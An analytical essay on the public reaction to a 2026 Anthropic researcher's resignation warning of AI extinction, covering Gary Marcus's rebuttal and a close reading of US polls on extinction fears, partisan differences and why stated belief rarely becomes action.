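On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), he had left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of a more cautious employer. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He said that the people building AI sincerely think it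 could kill everyone by the end of the decade, although many executives use milder language with the press.

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. In the reply he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could but still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Axios suggests that people inside and outside the AI companies heard this number differently. In a lab, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To everyone else, it sounded as if Boeing's head of safety had told passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The public's interpretation seems fair, since Hubinger named an event, a probability and a deadline.

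Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) puts the count at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. But these are counts of views, and one person can view the posts several times, so the number of people must be lower.

At first, some people called Hubinger's reply a blunder and others called it marketing. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an unsigned SmarterArticles blog post, reports that when President Trump was asked on 11 September whether extinction worried him, he said it didn't and that he was concerned instead about the United States failing to "win AI". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of deliberately slowing AI progress, which Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed. Amodei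 said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Coxon also told the BBC that colleagues were making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. Moving to the country would not help if AI killed everyone, so those colleagues may be preparing for a disaster that people could survive.

### Gary Marcus's reply

Coxon told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might be gone in five years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies' claims for years, responded on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calling such scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" (Marcus, 2026).

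Marcus doesn't believe machines are trying to take over, or that they will be any time soon. He adds that they aren't superintelligent yet, though he presumes they eventually will be, and that people could try unplugging them. His main objection is that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would still have to kill every last person, and he has never seen anyone who fears this explain with any sophistication how it would succeed. He thinks they are imagining a war between humans and machines without knowing anything about how wars work.

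Marcus takes Coxon seriously as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, because Coxon spent three years at the two companies. He finds it terrifying that people there have persuaded themselves to continue their work. But he doesn't think that training language models makes anyone an expert on human extinction.

He has many other worries about AI. In an interview published in the Taipei Times (2023), he described a scenario in which people use AI to manipulate markets, a government blames the wrong country for the chaos, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war. He also feared that disinformation would decide elections. Asked about extinction, he said, "I don't know." By 2026 he was also worried about the growing power of the AI companies, and he blamed people who warn of doom for attracting investors to them.

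His reply works better against Coxon's timetable than against Hubinger's estimate. You can be confident that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 and still give it a 10% chance by 2036, especially if you agree with Marcus that superintelligence is coming. His demand for a detailed account of how everyone would die is reasonable when the other person is nearly certain it will happen. But someone who says 10% already thinks it probably won't, and may give the difficulty of killing everyone as one reason.

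### What the pollsters asked

Politico commissioned the best-known poll from Public First, a London firm, which questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The margin of error was 2.2 points. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. In total, 78% saw at least some risk, and the remaining 15% didn't answer.

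Landymore (2026) reports the same poll, but the headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, is much stronger than the result supports. Public First asked how large the risk was, and a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified.

On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Like Marcus, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, while 33% were more worried about the agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that misuse by humans was the more common worry.

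Pollsters had asked similar questions before September. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) and The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) each report one poll, and SmarterArticles describes a third, which YouGov ran for Yahoo News.

| When | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Voters (YouGov) | AI could someday threaten the human race's existence | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
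| October 2025 | 1,770 adults (YouGov for Yahoo News) | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters (The Argument) | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | 2,064 adults (Public First) | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | 2,064 adults (Public First) | There is at least some risk, however small | 78% |
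| September 2026 | Adults (Quinnipiac) | Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |

The two polls in the table differed in wording and in whom they questioned, and "destroy humanity" may suggest something short of extinction, so the difference between their results probably isn't a trend. If it were, the share of people who think AI is likely to wipe out humanity would have halved between October 2025 and June 2026. That is hard to believe, because other polls found attitudes to AI becoming more negative over the same period.

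The 78% is also less new than it sounds, because about as many voters in both parties had agreed three years earlier that AI could someday threaten the human race.

### What was already rising

Measuring the effect of the September warnings would require asking the same question shortly before and shortly after them. The closest available is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. At the end of September, the figure was 53%. The large rise came before Coxon resigned, and the warnings had no visible effect on the figure. The warnings may still have changed what people think about extinction, since someone can expect AI to be useful at work and still believe it will eventually wipe out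 humanity.

Gallup (2026) also reported that attitudes to AI had already cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Axios notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres.

SmarterArticles says that the week of the warnings "did move the numbers", but it compares answers to two different questions. In 2025, 53% called destruction likely, and in 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance could reasonably have said in 2025 that destruction was not likely and in 2026 that the risk was at least moderate, without having changed their mind. Several warnings also came out that week, and Public First began its interviews the day after Amodei's essay, so even a perfect comparison could not separate his influence from Coxon's or Hubinger's.

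YouGov has the longest record on extinction itself. It asks how concerned people are, "if at all", about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. That November it was 43% of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023), and by the end of 2024 it had dropped to 36% of 1,110 adults (MarketingProfs). YouGov found concern rising again during 2025.

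#### A change on one side

The increase since 2023 is almost entirely on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives these figures for people concerned about AI causing the end of humanity:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Concern rose among liberals but not conservatives, probably because the two groups trust different people. Both saw the same three years of AI progress, so if people were only responding to what AI could do, concern should have risen in both groups. Trump has dismissed the fears, which may have kept conservatives' concern from rising, though his dismissals have not lowered it much. Liberals may also have become more suspicious of technology companies in general.

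Democrats were more worried about technology than Republicans even before Coxon's post. In an earlier YouGov survey about technology in general rather than AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans feared that some technology would end the human race. After the post, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

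Public First found a smaller divide. Of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and 17% of each group called destruction almost certain. Voters may be hardly divided on regulation. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) called the party differences negligible, though the institute wants AI regulation and has a reason to stress agreement. People may agree more easily on safety rules than on how alarmed to be, because they can want precautions without expecting a disaster.

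### Concern, risk and probability

People's concern about something depends on both how likely they think it is and how they feel about it. Suppose a new mother gives extinction by AI a 1% chance and lies awake thinking about it, while her neighbour gives it a 30% chance but doesn't dwell on it because he can't do anything about it. A poll about concern would count her and might miss him, though he would give a much higher answer if asked for a probability.

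"Some risk" is a much weaker claim than either. Anyone who puts the probability of extinction above zero ought to agree with it, including someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 30 million, which was the public's median answer when researchers asked for odds. The 78% is therefore compatible with almost any view of how large the danger is. "Moderate" is more informative but still vague, and the question was about AI eventually destroying humanity, while Hubinger's claim was about the next ten years.

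The figures are even weaker evidence of how people rank AI against other dangers. When YouGov asked about several possible causes of extinction in April 2023, at least four worried more people than AI did.

Agreeing with an alarming statement in a poll also has no consequences for the respondent. A person who tells Public First that the destruction of humanity is almost certain doesn't have to defend the answer, pay anything or change any plans. People can also choose answers to show support for their political side. In 2015 the political scientist John Bullock and colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers shrank the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by more than half. Pollsters can't use that method here, because people who correctly predicted extinction wouldn't be alive to be paid.

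Poll questions can at least include a trade-off. According to Sputnik, Public First also asked whether it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer. 43% said yes, while 37% preferred to run the risk and keep the lead. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, at least 20% of respondents saw such a risk but did not accept falling behind. This doesn't prove that they were insincere, because some may have thought that a rival country would build the same thing less carefully.

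### Belief and behaviour

People have kept using AI as their opinion of it has worsened. TechSpot reports that the share of Americans who said they never used AI tools fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026, while many more came to expect harm from AI. In the Yahoo News survey where 53% thought AI would probably destroy humanity, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

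People who say they fear extinction from AI may still use chatbots, just as people who fear climate change still drive to work. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because one person who stops using a chatbot doesn't make extinction any less likely.

The political rankings are harder to explain away. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. The poll also found that 25% of voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So among people who expected extinction, the share who gave AI priority was about

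2 / 27 ≈ 7%.

Among everyone else, the share was about 4 / 73, or 5%. Rounding could shift these figures by a few points, but believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether people treated AI as an important issue. Puck (2026) found a similarly low ranking in July, when 4% of voters named AI as the first or second most important issue facing the country. The same share named taxes, and twice as many named crime.

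SmarterArticles also points out that AI was not among the 16 worries listed in a Gallup survey of March 2026. Gallup chose the list, so AI's absence doesn't show how worried respondents were about it. SmarterArticles also cites a London march in February 2026 that drew about 300 people, which PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The march, the Gallup survey and both rankings date from before Coxon resigned, so none of them can show that people ignored his warning.

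Opinions on policy match the stated fears better, although support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. In September 2026 Public First made people choose between pausing and continuing development, and 48% said AI was "good enough" and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

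In October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. So most people want AI companies to be slower and more careful, while a minority want them to stop. Only 17% said extinction was almost certain, and it would be strange for someone who believed that to want companies only to slow down.

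### Why so little action?

One explanation is that the belief is shallow. Many people may have no settled opinion about extinction by AI and form one only when a pollster asks. That would help explain why answers change so much with the wording of the question, and why people who expect extinction have almost the same priorities as people who don't. The political scientist Philip Converse made a similar argument in 1964, after finding that many Americans' answers to the same policy questions changed almost at random over a few years.

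People might also believe in the danger but see nothing useful to do about it. Research on nuclear war supports this. In a 1987 review, the psychologist Susan Fiske concluded that most Americans favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons but did nothing to bring one about, whereas activists tended to believe that their efforts could make a difference. In June 1982, as many as a million people marched in New York against nuclear weapons. The marchers had a simple demand and a large movement to join, which people who fear AI have mostly lacked. But feeling unable to help can't explain the rankings, because naming AI as your top issue takes no more effort than naming the cost of living.

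Or the worry may be real but fade. YouGov's figure of 46% came a few weeks after a widely reported open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Twenty months later it was 36%, although AI had improved a great deal. Flood insurance sales follow a similar pattern. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that they jump in the year after a flood and then gradually return to their earlier level. The Argument's Lakshya Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then change very quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

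Each of these explanations could be true of different people. To find out how common each is, a pollster would have to ask the same people repeatedly how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction, how much they worry about it and what their priorities are. If their probability estimates swung widely without any news, that would suggest that many never had a firm belief. If the estimates held steady while worry and priority fell in the months after a warning, fading would be the better explanation.

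Researchers would need an experiment to test whether people lack a useful action. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Researchers could offer a random half of the panel a ready-made letter to their senator about the bill, with an honest account of how much such letters achieve, and then count how many in each half wrote to a senator. If people who expect extinction sent far more letters than others with the offer but not without it, they had probably been waiting for something to do. If they ignored the offer as often as everyone else, their belief might be shallow, or their worry might already have faded. Repeating the offer in the week after another alarming resignation would help researchers tell which.
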